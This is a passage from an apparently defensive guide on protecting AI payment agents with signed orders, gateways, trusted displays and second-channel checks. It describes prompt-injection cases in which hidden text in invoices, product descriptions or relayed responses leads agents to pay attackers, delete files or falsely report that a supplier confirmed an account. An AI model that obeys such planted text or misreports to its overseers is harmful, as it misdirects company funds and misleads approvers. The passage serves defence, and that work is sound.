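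Yu and colleagues got weaker results when they ran the automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. Without that number, Progent could not write a rule limiting payments to the correct account, so it allowed payments to the attacker's.

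Their own system, NOMOS, derives its rules from a company's written policy instead. For banking, it allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It stopped every payment to the attacker in 288 trials and completed 70.8% of legitimate tasks. However, Yu and colleagues were comparing a rival with their own product. There were also only 16 tasks, so the difference in legitimate tasks completed could be due to chance. NOMOS also refused to pay one genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

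Hidden instructions could still trigger payments to people the user had paid before. This happened in 8 of the 288 trials. With another model, it happened in 11 of 140, and the payments came to $41,250, including $40,000 sent in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. Yu and colleagues say that closing this gap would require tying each payment to a request for that payment. They did not test this, but a signed order for a single payment provides such a link.

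Their work also shows that a gateway can block the tasks it is supposed to protect. A model turned a retailer's policy, "authenticate the user before any action", into a rule that blocked the two tools needed to authenticate anyone. Without automatic checks for such mistakes, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A company that requires signatures should make sure its agent can still ask for one.

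The table applies these designs to the invoice agent, assuming that the forged message reaches the agent as if the director had typed it.

| Design | Forged order from the director | New account number in an invoice | Hidden request for an extra payment to a known supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the exact payment | Blocked | Blocked unless she signs the new number | Blocked |
| CaMeL or Fides | Paid | Blocked if the policy requires a trusted number | Blocked |
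| Progent | Paid | Depends on whether the task names the account | Depends on how narrow the rules are |
| NOMOS | Paid if the order names the account | Blocked, even if genuine | Can be paid |

Signatures do best here because the director has already decided every detail, which takes up her time. For the many small payments that don't justify a signature, the other designs give the company protection it would otherwise lack.

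### What the model's own refusal adds

An attack behind a gateway succeeds only if the model attempts the action and the gateway allows it:

harm rate = share of attacks the model attempts × share of those attempts the gateway allows

If the gateway requires a signature, it blocks every unsigned order, so no money leaves whatever the model decides. In a confused deputy attack, someone tricks the agent into misusing its own authority. The gateway allows everything within that authority, so the harm rate depends entirely on the model.

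In Leong's sandbox, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's deletion inside the token's scope in all 14 of their trials. With the larger output limit, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 8 of 14. Under the same limit, it made at least one deletion in 49 of 50 approved requests, so it was not simply reluctant to delete files. Fourteen trials are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a model can stop some attacks that pass every other check.

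Shi and colleagues tested this combination on a larger scale. AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% of the time with the Progent gateway added. With the same gateway, they succeeded 1.0% of the time against GPT-4o. The gateway stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-4o, and switching to the more resistant model roughly halved the remainder, although the two models differ in other ways too.

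The model also covers actions that the gateway doesn't check. A hidden instruction might get the agent to tell the director that Harlow has confirmed its new account. This involves no payment tool, so neither a signature check nor Progent would block the message, and the director might sign an order because of it. A model that recognises the instruction can leave the false statement out of its report and warn her about the invoice.

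The company should therefore let the model decline a payment that the gateway would allow, but give it no way to approve one that the gateway blocks. A mistaken refusal then delays the payment, and a model that the thief has fooled still can't pay him without a valid order.

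## Protect the step at which people sign

Once the gateway blocks every payment that lacks a valid order from the finance director, the thief's best plan is to obtain one. This is the most serious objection to the rule, because an order signed with the director's key will verify even if she misread the screen, lost the key or believed a lie.

### The screen shows one payment and the device signs another

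On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft recorded up to then. The money was in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, describe how the thieves obtained those signatures without stealing anyone's key.

Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, which supplies such wallets. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website's code. The altered code behaved normally until a Bybit signer came to approve a transfer. It then sent a different transaction to be signed, and afterwards restored the original on the website. The signers thought they were moving money between Bybit's own wallets, but they gave the thieves control of the whole wallet. DL News reported that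 investigators from the security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself.

According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware device. Checking might not have helped much, because in Rivas and colleagues' reconstruction, both the genuine and false requests consisted largely of data that people can't read. The most important difference was a number for the type of operation, and Bybit had made a genuine transfer of the same type the month before.

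The remedy is a trusted display, a screen separate from the agent that shows the approver exactly what she will sign. For the £48,000 payment, the director could use a small device with its own screen and button. The device receives the payment record, displays the payee, the full account number and the amount, and signs that same record when she presses the button. It must produce the display from the record itself, because a thief could falsify a separate description sent from her computer.

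A trusted display works best when orders are simple. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet allowed far more kinds of transaction than the exchange needed, and that a wallet limited to ordinary transfers could have shown the signers something readable. A company can apply the same idea by having the device reject any record it can't display fully in words.

Bybit also had nothing like a gateway. The wallet acted on any transaction with enough signatures, so the thieves could submit the signed transaction themselves. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service might have prevented the theft by checking transactions against fixed policies. Such a service would reject an order to hand over an entire account, even one with three valid signatures.

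### Malware on the signing machine

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers that Bangladesh's central bank used to send payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that connects banks. They first obtained the credentials that the bank used to approve payments, according to Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform*. They then sent nearly three dozen requests. They tried to steal $951 million, the amount in the title of BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m*. They got away with $81 million, according to a US criminal complaint described in IELR Blog's *U.S. Unseals Criminal Complaint Against North Korean Programmer for Cyber Attacks* (2018).

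The false orders came from the bank's own terminals and passed authentication, so the receiving banks could not have detected the fraud by checking credentials.

The thieves also tampered with the records that would have exposed the theft. Fortune (2016) reported BAE Systems' finding that the malware could delete outgoing requests from the bank's database, intercept incoming confirmations and alter the account balances in the logs. It also manipulated the printer that produced paper copies of transfers. The bank had several ways to notice a false payment, but they all depended on the same compromised system.

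ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* describes four computers and four servers that nobody monitored, on a network connected to the internet without a firewall. A company can do much better at little cost by keeping one computer only for signing payments. It should also have the bank send confirmations to a different person on a different device. A clerk who compares the day's orders with a statement downloaded on another computer will see a payment that malware has hidden from the director.

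The agent should not run on the signing computer. An agent that can run commands there can do much of what the malware did in Bangladesh, and a hidden instruction in an invoice might make it try.

A hardware key makes this harder. It is a small device that stores the private key and signs orders without releasing the key to the computer. If each signature requires a button press, malware can't sign 30 orders overnight. But malware can wait until the director wants to sign a genuine order and send the device a false one instead. If the device has no screen, she can't see which order she is signing.

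### A stolen key

Thieves who have a copy of the private key don't need the director's computer. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to break into email accounts. Microsoft's systems used the key to sign tokens, which showed its email servers that a user had logged in, so the hackers could make valid tokens for other people's accounts. They read email at more than 20 organisations, including the US State Department, for about a month before the State Department noticed.

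Two other mistakes made the theft worse. The key was from 2016 and should have been retired years earlier. It was also meant only for consumer accounts, but an error in the checking software let it work for business accounts too. Aviv and colleagues list a similar threat to AP2, that a key issued for one role could be accepted for another. The company's record of public keys should therefore state what each key may sign and when it expires, and the gateway should check both.

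Once the company knows or suspects that a thief has the director's key, it must revoke it, which means telling the gateway to stop accepting it. Until then, the thief can sign whatever the director could. If the company limits how much one key can authorise in a day,

largest loss = daily limit × days until the gateway stops accepting the key

With a daily limit of £100,000 and a delay of five days, the company could lose £500,000. If the bank sends a message to the director's phone after every payment, she might notice on the first day, which would limit the loss to £100,000.

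Revocation also has to cover orders that the director appears to have signed before the theft, because a thief with her key can put any date on an order. The gateway should reject all unpaid orders signed with the old key, including standing approvals. The director will then have to sign the genuine ones again, which will delay some supplier payments. For orders already paid, the company should keep the old public key and a record of when it was valid. Aviv and colleagues warn that after a change of keys, a company without such records may be unable to verify its own past transactions in a dispute.

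Revoking a key should be easy, but replacing one should be hard. If a caller falsely reports that the director has lost her key, revoking it delays the company by a day. If the same caller persuades the help desk to register a new key in her name, he can sign payments. A director who has lost her key can't sign the request for a new one, so two other managers should sign it after seeing her in person.

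### A signer who believes the thief

None of these defences helps if the director wants to make the payment because a criminal has deceived her. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 138,345 cases of such fraud in the first half of 2026, with losses of £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, in which people typically pay for goods that never arrive.

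The figures for businesses are more useful here. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association UK Finance, separates fraud by people posing as suppliers from fraud by people posing as bosses, which the FBI's total does not. These are its 2025 figures for businesses and other non-personal accounts.

| Who the thief pretends to be | Cases | Lost | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
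| A supplier or other payee with new bank details | 1,217 | £28.0 million | £10.6 million |
| The chief executive or another senior manager | 171 | £4.8 million | £1.1 million |

Requiring the manager's own signature should stop most fraudsters who pose as managers but few who pose as suppliers, and the second group took almost six times as much money. On these figures, a company that only added signatures would mainly be protecting itself against the smaller source of losses.

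In 2025, losses to false suppliers fell by 13% and losses to false managers by 56%, while authorised fraud as a whole rose. The average business victim of a false supplier still lost about £23,000. Larger companies can't count on a refund, because the mandatory reimbursement rules cover only individuals, charities and very small businesses, normally up to £85,000.

Secure login doesn't stop people from being tricked into making a payment. *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026) cites a report by European regulators which found that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers from 2022 to 2024. The same report found evidence that strong authentication was reducing fraud, particularly on cards, so companies shouldn't abandon it.

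The best remedy is still to call the supplier on a number the company has used before. The UK's National Crime Agency recommends this over replying to the email. UK banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, and warn the payer if they differ. That check would catch a thief who had the £48,000 sent to an account in his own name. As Salvador notes, a matching name doesn't prove that the goods arrived or that the price is right.

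An agent that looks up the supplier's phone number has to take it from the company's own records. A number on the invoice might belong to the thief, whose accomplice would confirm everything.

### The agent prepares what the director signs

An agent gives the thief another way to get a genuine signature, because it prepares the record that the director signs. If hidden text leads the agent to add a note saying that Harlow has confirmed the new account, the director may sign even though her trusted display is accurate and her key is safe.

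A human assistant could make the same mistake, but the agent may prepare every payment, and a thief can send it many versions of a hidden instruction without anyone becoming suspicious.

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether text from a seller could influence what an agent offers a buyer. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made-up customer data. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In one condition, a merchant had hidden instructions in a product description to make the agent rank that product first.

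| Condition | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | No irrelevant product ranked first |
| Hidden instructions in a product description | 10 | The merchant's product ranked first in all 10 |
| A user asks for other customers' data | 10 | The system revealed data in 2 |

Nobody broke a signature in any of these trials. The mandates correctly recorded what the user was about to buy, but the merchant had influenced the choice.

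The result is weaker than a 100% success rate suggests. In four of the ten successful trials, the product partly fitted the request, so the hidden text may not have been the only reason for its ranking. With only ten trials, the true success rate could also be as low as about 70%, and the rate at which the system revealed data could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues measured the product's ranking, not purchases, and tested one shopping request with one model that is now old. Still, the seller needed only a product description and no special access.

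### Forty-eight threats to AP2

In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues published a broader analysis of version 0.2 of the protocol. They assumed that the cryptography worked and attackers could not forge signatures, then looked for ways attackers could still cause harm. They found 48 threats and grouped them by what each one corrupts.

| What the attack corrupts | Threats |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 |
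| The identity or authority behind a signature | 9 |
| The software, services or contacts that the system trusts | 13 |
| The link between a mandate and the current transaction | 9 |
| The evidence of who was responsible | 7 |

They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one of five ways of installing AP2. The score combines two numbers from 0 to 10, one for conventional severity and one for how much the use of an agent adds to the danger:

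score = 0.97 × (conventional severity + agent factors) / 2

A score of 7.0 or more counts as high. Planting false information for the agent to read before signing got 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for agent factors, so its score was 7.2.

Under the formula, even a threat with the maximum severity of 10 needs at least 4.5 points for agent factors to count as high. Theft of a signing key isn't among the eight threats, although a thief with the key could sign anything its owner could. Aviv and colleagues had eight other experts apply the same scoring method to a sample of 25 threats, and these experts arrived at the same risk level in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people can apply the method consistently, but not that its ranking is right for a particular company deciding what to protect first. The scores also assume that the company has no defences in place.

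Aviv and colleagues then demonstrated five attacks, which between them used all eight high-risk threats.

| Result of the attack | Weakness | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A merchant can charge $80 for a camera when the buyer's limit was $50 | The agent bases the spending limit on the merchant's claims | Fixed rules outside the model, and a display of the exact limit |
| A competitor gets a wallet provider to act for it | Shared tools don't establish who is calling | A signed identity and role on every call |
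| A merchant gets payment credentials for a rival's customer | The wallet provider doesn't keep merchants' records apart | Separate records and keys for each merchant |
| A purchase falls back to the older version of AP2 | The agent accepts a near match for the protocol's address | An exact match, with no fallback |
| A thief with a stolen card avoids an extra identity check | The wallet provider believes unsigned risk data from the agent | Signed risk data from an approved source only |

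The camera attack is the most relevant to the director. The buyer asks the agent to buy one camera later for no more than $50. The merchant claims that the final price could reach $80, and the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. A second agent is supposed to catch such changes, but somebody has loosened its instructions, so it gives no warning. The buyer sees the $80 limit, accepts the explanation that it allows some headroom, and approves the mandate. When the merchant later charges $80, every signature is valid and the charge is within the limit.

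The display in this attack shows the $80 correctly, but it fails because the buyer has a plausible reason to ignore the difference and because "no restriction" is easy to miss. Aviv and colleagues propose two defences that don't require the buyer to be unusually alert: the trusted surface would reject any limit above the buyer's original request, and it would say explicitly when the mandate names no payee.

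These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they would succeed. Aviv and colleagues ran them on their own test system, and the camera attack assumes that the buyer accepts the merchant's explanation. They also did not examine whether a card network or bank would have caught the payments later.

### Keep the agent's wording off the signing screen

For the invoice agent, the best defence is to let the agent propose the payment but not describe it. Conventional software can write the description from the payment record and the company's own files. For example, the director's screen might show:

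*Pay Harlow Fittings £48,000 for invoice 2291. The company has never paid this account. The account number came from an email. Nobody has confirmed it by phone.*

The software fills in each sentence from a fixed list. The last sentence changes only after a clerk has called the supplier and signed a record of the call. The agent may believe that Harlow has confirmed the account, but it cannot put that on the screen. The director can read the agent's explanation elsewhere, after she has seen the facts.

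Hiding the agent's note also removes useful information. The agent might have noticed that Harlow's invoice charges twice for the same delivery, and a fixed list has no sentence for that. One solution is to let the agent add warnings but not reassurances. It could attach a note to any payment that it thinks the director should refuse, and a false warning would take her only a few minutes to check.

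Even accurate wording can't make up for what the agent leaves out. If the agent has chosen one of three suppliers, as in the shoe experiment, the screen will accurately describe a purchase that the director might not have made if she had seen all three offers. For large purchases, the software could list the other offers and their prices. The agent also shouldn't control when requests arrive, because a thief would benefit from one that appears just before the office closes, when the director is tired. The software can sort requests by due date and show unusual ones first.

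Someone might also change the agent's instructions after the model has produced them. Many companies connect agents to a model through a relay, an outside service that forwards messages between them, often to save money. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay can read and alter everything it forwards. On one general benchmark, changing a single field misdirected the agent while it still completed the user's own task in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. A director who checked the agent's log afterwards might find nothing wrong.

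Luo and colleagues propose that the company that runs the model sign the parts of each response that cause actions. A small program beside the agent would check the signature before the agent acted. In their tests, this caught every altered response, wrongly rejected none and added almost no delay. However, the method needs the model company's cooperation, and the signature would show only that the model produced the account number, so the check would pass even if the model had copied the number from the thief's email.

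A trusted display covers part of this gap without anyone else's help. If a relay changes the account number before the director signs, her screen will show the changed number, and the software will report that the company has never paid that account. If the relay changes it after she signs, the gateway will find that the number doesn't match the one in her signed order.

### Two approvers

Many companies already require two people to approve large payments, and the National Crime Agency recommends involving a second colleague. Requiring two signatures stops a dishonest director from paying a firm she secretly owns, unless her colleague is part of the scheme. It also stops a thief who has stolen only one key from paying himself.

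Its value against false requests depends on whether the approvers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each misses 20% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same one is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

Two approvers then miss only 4%.

Now suppose both approvers read the same screen and a thief can sometimes falsify it. Of every 100 bad requests, 15 come with a false screen that would fool anybody. Each approver misses those 15 and another 5 through ordinary mistakes, which again makes 20. They will rarely make the same ordinary mistake, so on average both miss only about 0.3 requests that way. Together they miss about 15.3%, nearly four times the result of the simple calculation. A third approver reading the same screen would reduce this only to about 15.0%.

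The thief can also choose to falsify the screen that the approvers share. If he succeeds every time, two approvers will miss as many of his requests as one. This is roughly what happened at Bybit. According to Blockworks, Bybit's chief executive said that all the signers had seen the same false interface, which showed the correct address. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that wallets with several signers are not secure if someone can deceive the signers.

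In the earlier invented example of a £48,000 payment with a 1 in 2,000 chance of fraud, the average loss without any check is £24 per payment. One approver who misses 20% of frauds reduces it to £4.80. A second, independent approver reduces it to £0.96. That saves £3.84, more than the £2.30 that a signature costs. A second approver who reads the same screen as the first saves only £1.13, so the company would lose money by asking him.

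The company should give the approvers different checks to do, as well as different devices, so that they are more independent. The director could check the payment on her trusted display, while the purchasing manager compares the invoice with the original order and calls Harlow on the number in his own records. He should start from those records rather than the agent's summary. A second AI agent that reads the same email isn't a good substitute for him.

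Separate checks take longer than two quick clicks, and both people have to be available. The company can reserve them for new accounts, very large payments and changes to keys or limits. It should also tell each approver what the other has not checked. Otherwise the director may assume that the purchasing manager has phoned the supplier, while he assumes from her signature that she has.

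## Decide what happens to unsigned instructions

Even if a company sets up signing well, some genuine instructions will arrive without a valid signature. The finance director may have left her key at home or emailed an instruction out of habit. The company has to decide beforehand what its agent and gateway will do with such instructions.

Most of the orders that fail the check will be genuine. Take the earlier invented figures for payments to a changed bank account: 1 instruction in 2,000 is fraudulent, the check stops 60% of frauds, and it wrongly blocks 2% of genuine instructions. Out of 20,000 instructions, 10 are frauds, and the check blocks six of them along with about 400 genuine orders. The chance that a blocked order is fraudulent is then

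6 / (6 + 400) ≈ 1.5%

At those odds, paying the £48,000 anyway would lose about £710 on average, while a delay costs £40. But a company that rejected every blocked order would lose about 67 genuine ones for each fraud it stopped. It usually makes more sense to hold the payment and check whether the order is genuine.

### Four possible responses

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
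| Decline | No approver could make the action acceptable | Someone presents an order that the gateway has already carried out |
| Hold and ask the registered approver | The order may be genuine and can wait | The £48,000 payment |
| Carry out only the reversible part | Some of the work is harmless whoever asked for it | Entering the invoice in the accounts |
| Use an emergency procedure | Waiting would do serious harm and nobody who normally signs is available | An insurance premium due at midnight |

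A company can combine the middle two options, so that the agent prepares the payment while it waits. For a deletion, the agent might move the files to a folder that only an administrator can empty, as long as no other program needs them where they are.

Some steps only look reversible. Replacing Harlow's account number in the supplier directory takes a second to undo, but until somebody changes it back, every payment to Harlow could go to the thief, so that change has to wait for a signature too.

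Stopping halfway can also do damage. Anthropic compares this to surgery, where a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop partway through. For example, if an agent replacing a system's administrator removes the old one and the gateway then blocks the appointment of the new one, nobody can run the system. The gateway should check the whole job before the agent starts.

### The steps for the £48,000 payment

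1. The gateway blocks the payment, records the reason and sets a deadline based on the invoice's due date.
2. The agent enters the invoice in the accounts and drafts the payment record. It leaves the supplier directory alone.
3. Ordinary software alerts the director through the app on her registered device. Nobody replies to the email.
4. If she did not send the order, she cancels it and the company looks for similar messages. If she did, the payment stays on hold, because the thief may have fooled her as well.
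5. A clerk calls Harlow on the number in the company's directory, asks for the new account number and signs a record of the answer.
6. If the numbers match, the director signs the exact payment on her trusted display, and the gateway checks it as usual.
7. If the deadline passes without an answer, the software alerts her deputy. It never treats silence as approval.

The call in step 5 is a second-channel check, which means confirming a request by a route that the requester did not choose and does not control. Calling a number in the email's signature block does not qualify. Neither does an incoming call from "Harlow's accounts department" ten minutes after the gateway blocked the payment, even if the voice is familiar.

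The directory can fail too, if the thief planned ahead. He might have written in January that Harlow had a new phone number, and waited until March to announce the new bank account. The clerk should check when each number was added to the directory, and call an older one if the latest is recent. She should also ask Harlow to read out the account number rather than reading it out herself, since a busy person may say yes to anything that sounds routine.

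The call doesn't replace the director's signature. If a clerk's note could release the money on its own, a thief who can't forge a signature would target the clerk.

### Why a stop order needs less proof

Orders to stop a payment, freeze an account or revoke a key should usually take effect without a signature. The person who notices a fraud may be a junior clerk without a signing key. And if a thief has stolen the director's only key, requiring her signature to revoke keys could leave the thief as the only person able to revoke it.

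The costs are also lopsided. Let g be the chance that a warning is genuine, B the loss that a freeze would then prevent, and C the cost of a freeze if the warning is false. A freeze is worthwhile when

g · B > (1 − g) · C, or g > C / (B + C)

For the Harlow payment, B is £48,000 and C is £40, so a warning justifies a freeze if it has at least a 1 in 1,200 chance of being true. An anonymous phone call would probably meet that threshold.

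Anthropic draws a similar distinction in Claude's constitution, which calls for more caution with unverified instructions that loosen the model's behaviour than with those that tighten it. For example, suppose a company has told Claude that it may swear, and a user's message then includes text, supposedly from the company, that tells it not to. Claude can comply without working out who wrote the text, because it would stop swearing if the user asked.

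For the same reason, the exception should cover only unverified orders that the agent would accept from the least trusted person who might have sent them. Any clerk at the company may ask for a day's delay on one supplier's payment, so a thief gets no extra power by posing as the director to request it. But no clerk may stop the wages of 200 people, so the agent should refuse an unsigned order to do so, even if the order sounds cautious.

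Some orders use protective words like "stop" or "revoke" but make a later theft easier. One example is "Stop the fraud alerts, they're all false." Another is "Revoke the purchasing manager's access," if he is the second approver and the system then accepts one signature instead of two. These orders need a signature, as does any order to lift a freeze.

### A false order to stop payroll

Suppose the director has signed this month's payroll of £400,000, and the bank needs the file by 5 p.m. on Thursday. At 3 p.m. that day, a thief emails the agent in her name, claiming that someone has broken into the company's accounts and telling it to stop every payment immediately. He may want to extort money, or he may plan a second email asking the agent to pay everyone through a new provider.

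If a false stop would cost the company £30,000 in penalties, emergency loans to staff and lost goodwill, the formula gives a minimum g of about 7%, even if a genuine warning would save the entire payroll. An unsigned email may not be that credible, and it would become less credible over time as more people learn that an email can stop payroll and send one.

Anthropic describes stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful when discussing requests to pause the model, which it asks Claude to follow if they genuinely come from Anthropic. Elsewhere it warns that people may deceive a model to trigger a harmful intervention. Stopping payroll could do harm, since some of those 200 people will have rent due on Friday.

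One option is to let an unsigned stop instruction pause payroll briefly, and only once. At 3 p.m. the gateway pauses the file, and software phones the director and the payroll manager. Either can end or extend the pause with a signature. If neither has answered by 4.30, the gateway sends the wages of everyone whose account and pay match last month's, and holds the rest. This works only if the signed order lists each payment separately.

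If three people have changed banks, a false alarm delays three wages instead of 200. If the warning was true and someone had redirected salaries, those salaries are among the ones still on hold. The compromise fails if the thief redirected salaries last month and nobody complained, but in that case stopping this payroll would solve only part of the company's problem.

When the pause ends, only payments that already had a valid signature go out, so a thief can't use a false alarm to get an unsigned payment approved by default.

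### Approvals that another agent passes on

An approval may also arrive second-hand. For example, the invoice agent might ask another agent to contact the director and be told that she has approved the £48,000. The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution has no specific rule for approvals relayed by other agents, and its general rules cover some parts of the case better than others.

When Claude directs copies of itself as subagents, Anthropic wants it to treat their output as information, not as instructions from a principal (a person or body whose instructions the model is meant to follow). If a subagent reports that "the director has approved it", Claude should therefore check that claim.

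Messages in the other direction are supposed to get more trust, because the Claude that directs the work counts as an operator or user for its subagents. If a thief hijacks the invoice agent and uses it to tell a payment subagent that the director agreed, the subagent has some reason to believe the message. Anthropic asks for less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows, but the subagent still has to judge whether to make the payment.

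Agents should therefore pass on the director's signed record itself. The gateway can check the record no matter how many agents have handled it, and can ignore anything they add about what she said.

### When nobody can sign

If only one person holds a signing key, urgent payments stop whenever she is ill or on a flight. If she is unavailable on 10% of working days, adding a deputy who is away equally often and independently reduces the stoppages to 1% of days. People's holidays tend to coincide, so the true figure will be higher, especially in August. Each deputy needs a personal key, and perhaps a lower payment limit, because each additional key holder gives thieves another person to deceive.

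Losing a key causes the same delay with less warning. The director can register a spare hardware key in advance and keep it in a safe. If she loses the one she carries, she revokes it and signs with the spare, so the company doesn't have to replace a key in a hurry.

An attacker can also wear out the approver with a flood of unsigned requests. The software should send her only requests that match an open purchase order or come from a logged-in employee, with a daily limit for each employee. Requests over the limit stay on hold. The limit must apply to the account that sent the request rather than the name in it, or an attacker could use up Harlow's limit by sending 10 emails in Harlow's name.

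Staff giving up on the agent is the failure a company is least likely to notice. A clerk who has waited two days for a signature may log in to the bank's website and pay the invoice by hand. The supplier has no reason to complain and the gateway's records show nothing wrong, even though the payment skipped the gateway's checks. The company can find these payments by comparing its bank statement with the gateway's records every week. If there are many, it should find out why signing takes so long before it blames the clerk. It should also remove bank logins that people no longer need.

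### An emergency procedure with limits

Suppose a £12,000 insurance premium is due at midnight, and the director and her deputy are on the same flight. The company needs a way to pay, but thieves also often claim that a payment is urgent. These invented rules would keep the exception narrow.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | One payment, to an account the company has paid before |
| Cap | £15,000 per payment and £30,000 in any 30 days |
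| People | Two named managers, each with a personal key, neither of whom made the request |
| Expiry | Four hours, for a single use |
| Review | Someone uninvolved examines the payment within two working days, and the procedure stays locked until then |

The premium qualifies, but the £48,000 payment does not, because it is too large and would go to a new account. The rule excludes such payments intentionally, since a late invoice is rarely an emergency. Even a thief who fooled both managers every time could take no more than £30,000 in 30 days, and only through an account the company already pays.

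The two managers, not the agent, decide whether there is an emergency. They sign the instruction with their own keys, which ordinarily can't authorise payments. Without their signatures, the agent would still be acting on an unsigned instruction, only from more people. If the signing system has broken down, they can arrange the payment directly with the bank, using a procedure they and the bank agreed on earlier.

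Emergencies involving data or access need different limits. If someone has published customer records by mistake, the agent can make the page private immediately and leave the deletion for later. An engineer who must repair a failed system could get four hours of access that excludes the signing keys, the spending limits and the gateway.

### Who bears the loss

If a thief gets the money anyway, the company will want its bank to refund it. In the United States, most wire transfers between businesses are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. It normally requires the bank to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. LexBlog's *Court rejects transactional analysis as requirement for commercially reasonable security procedure* (2014) explains the two ways a bank can shift that loss to the customer. The law of agency may bind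 the customer to the order, for instance because an employee with authority gave it. Or the bank may have followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that it and the customer had agreed on. In the second case, the customer can still recover the money by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's people or systems, but that is often difficult.

The best-known example involves Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company. According to the Western District of Missouri's decision in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, BancorpSouth received an internet request on 17 March 2010 to wire $440,000 from Choice's trust account. The money went through an intermediary bank to an institution in Cyprus. Choice had not ordered the transfer and sued the bank.

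BancorpSouth's security procedures included passwords, device authentication, daily transfer limits and dual control, which required two employees to approve every transfer. Its customer Choice Escrow and Land Title had declined dual control, and the trial court ruled against Choice (Krebs on Security, 2013). A federal appeals court agreed in 2014, holding that the loss fell on Choice because the bank's procedures were commercially reasonable and the bank had followed them and accepted the transfer order in good faith (Justia, *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, 2014). The court did not require the bank to analyse each transaction for signs of fraud. The Arizona Banker (2014) notes that Choice knew dual control was a reasonable safeguard and accepted the risk of a weaker one.

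Banks don't always win. The article for lawyers *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) contrasts that case with *Patco v. People's United Bank*, in which another appeals court found a bank's procedures commercially unreasonable in 2012. Also in 2012, according to Krebs on Security, a California escrow firm that had lost nearly $400,000 got a settlement from its bank covering the loss and its legal fees.

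Part of the two courts' reasoning applies to AI agents, though neither court was considering one. A company that declines its bank's offer of dual control because two approvals would slow its agent would be in much the same position as Choice.

The company's own signature rule may not help it in court, because liability under Article 4A depends on the procedure that the company and its bank agreed on. If the bank checks only the gateway's credential, anyone who steals that credential can send orders that pass the agreed procedure, even though the director signed nothing. The company could ask the bank to add her signature to the procedure. If the bank agreed and then paid without checking the signature, it could not claim to have followed the procedure.

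The outcome is harder to predict when a hidden instruction makes the agent send the payment itself. The law of agency developed for people and organisations that act for others, so a court would have to decide whether an order from manipulated software binds the company that runs it. Even if the order isn't binding, the company might lose because the order came from its own system and passed the bank's checks. The bank has an even stronger case if a thief deceived the director into signing, because she did authorise the payment.

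Payment firms also regard authorisation by agents as unsettled. In PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, says the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it. The director's signed order would be good evidence on both questions if the bank receives a copy. If the order goes only to the company's gateway, the bank can prove only that the payment request came from the gateway.

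## Train the model to refuse without a valid signature

A gateway blocks an unsigned payment whatever the model does, but it doesn't control the model's other actions. One model might request the £48,000 payment ten times in slightly different ways and tell the supplier that the money is coming. A better-trained model would make no request, explain that the signature is missing and ask the finance director for it. This training would also give some protection if the company had forgotten to put a tool behind the gateway.

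Most companies can't train a leading model. They can fine-tune a smaller one (train it further on their own examples) or ask their supplier for the behaviour they want. Either way, somebody has to define that behaviour exactly.

### Define the behaviour

Models can't reliably verify signatures. *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023) dealt with this by moving the signing and checking into a separate interface called Shield. Similarly, the company's software can check the director's signature and give the model the result in a protected field, a part of the input that only this software can fill. For the £48,000 payment, the field might contain confirmation that the signature is valid, the director's name as signer, the amount, the Harlow account to be paid, and the order's expiry time of 5 p.m. on 12 March.

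Training should then teach the model to do the following:

- Before a high-stakes action, compare the action with the field.
- Give no weight to claims of verification anywhere else, including emails, documents, tool results and messages from other agents.
- Hold the action if the field is empty, reports a failed check or describes a different action.

The software can protect the field by deleting its special markers from all other text, but the model must also be trained to base its actions on what the field contains. Leong trained probes on the internal activity of four open-weight models, and the probes identified how a passage's source was marked 97.5% to 100% of the time. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. The models therefore register such markers, but Leong's experiments don't show that they use them when choosing an action. Ye and colleagues found that writing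 style can influence models more than the markers do.

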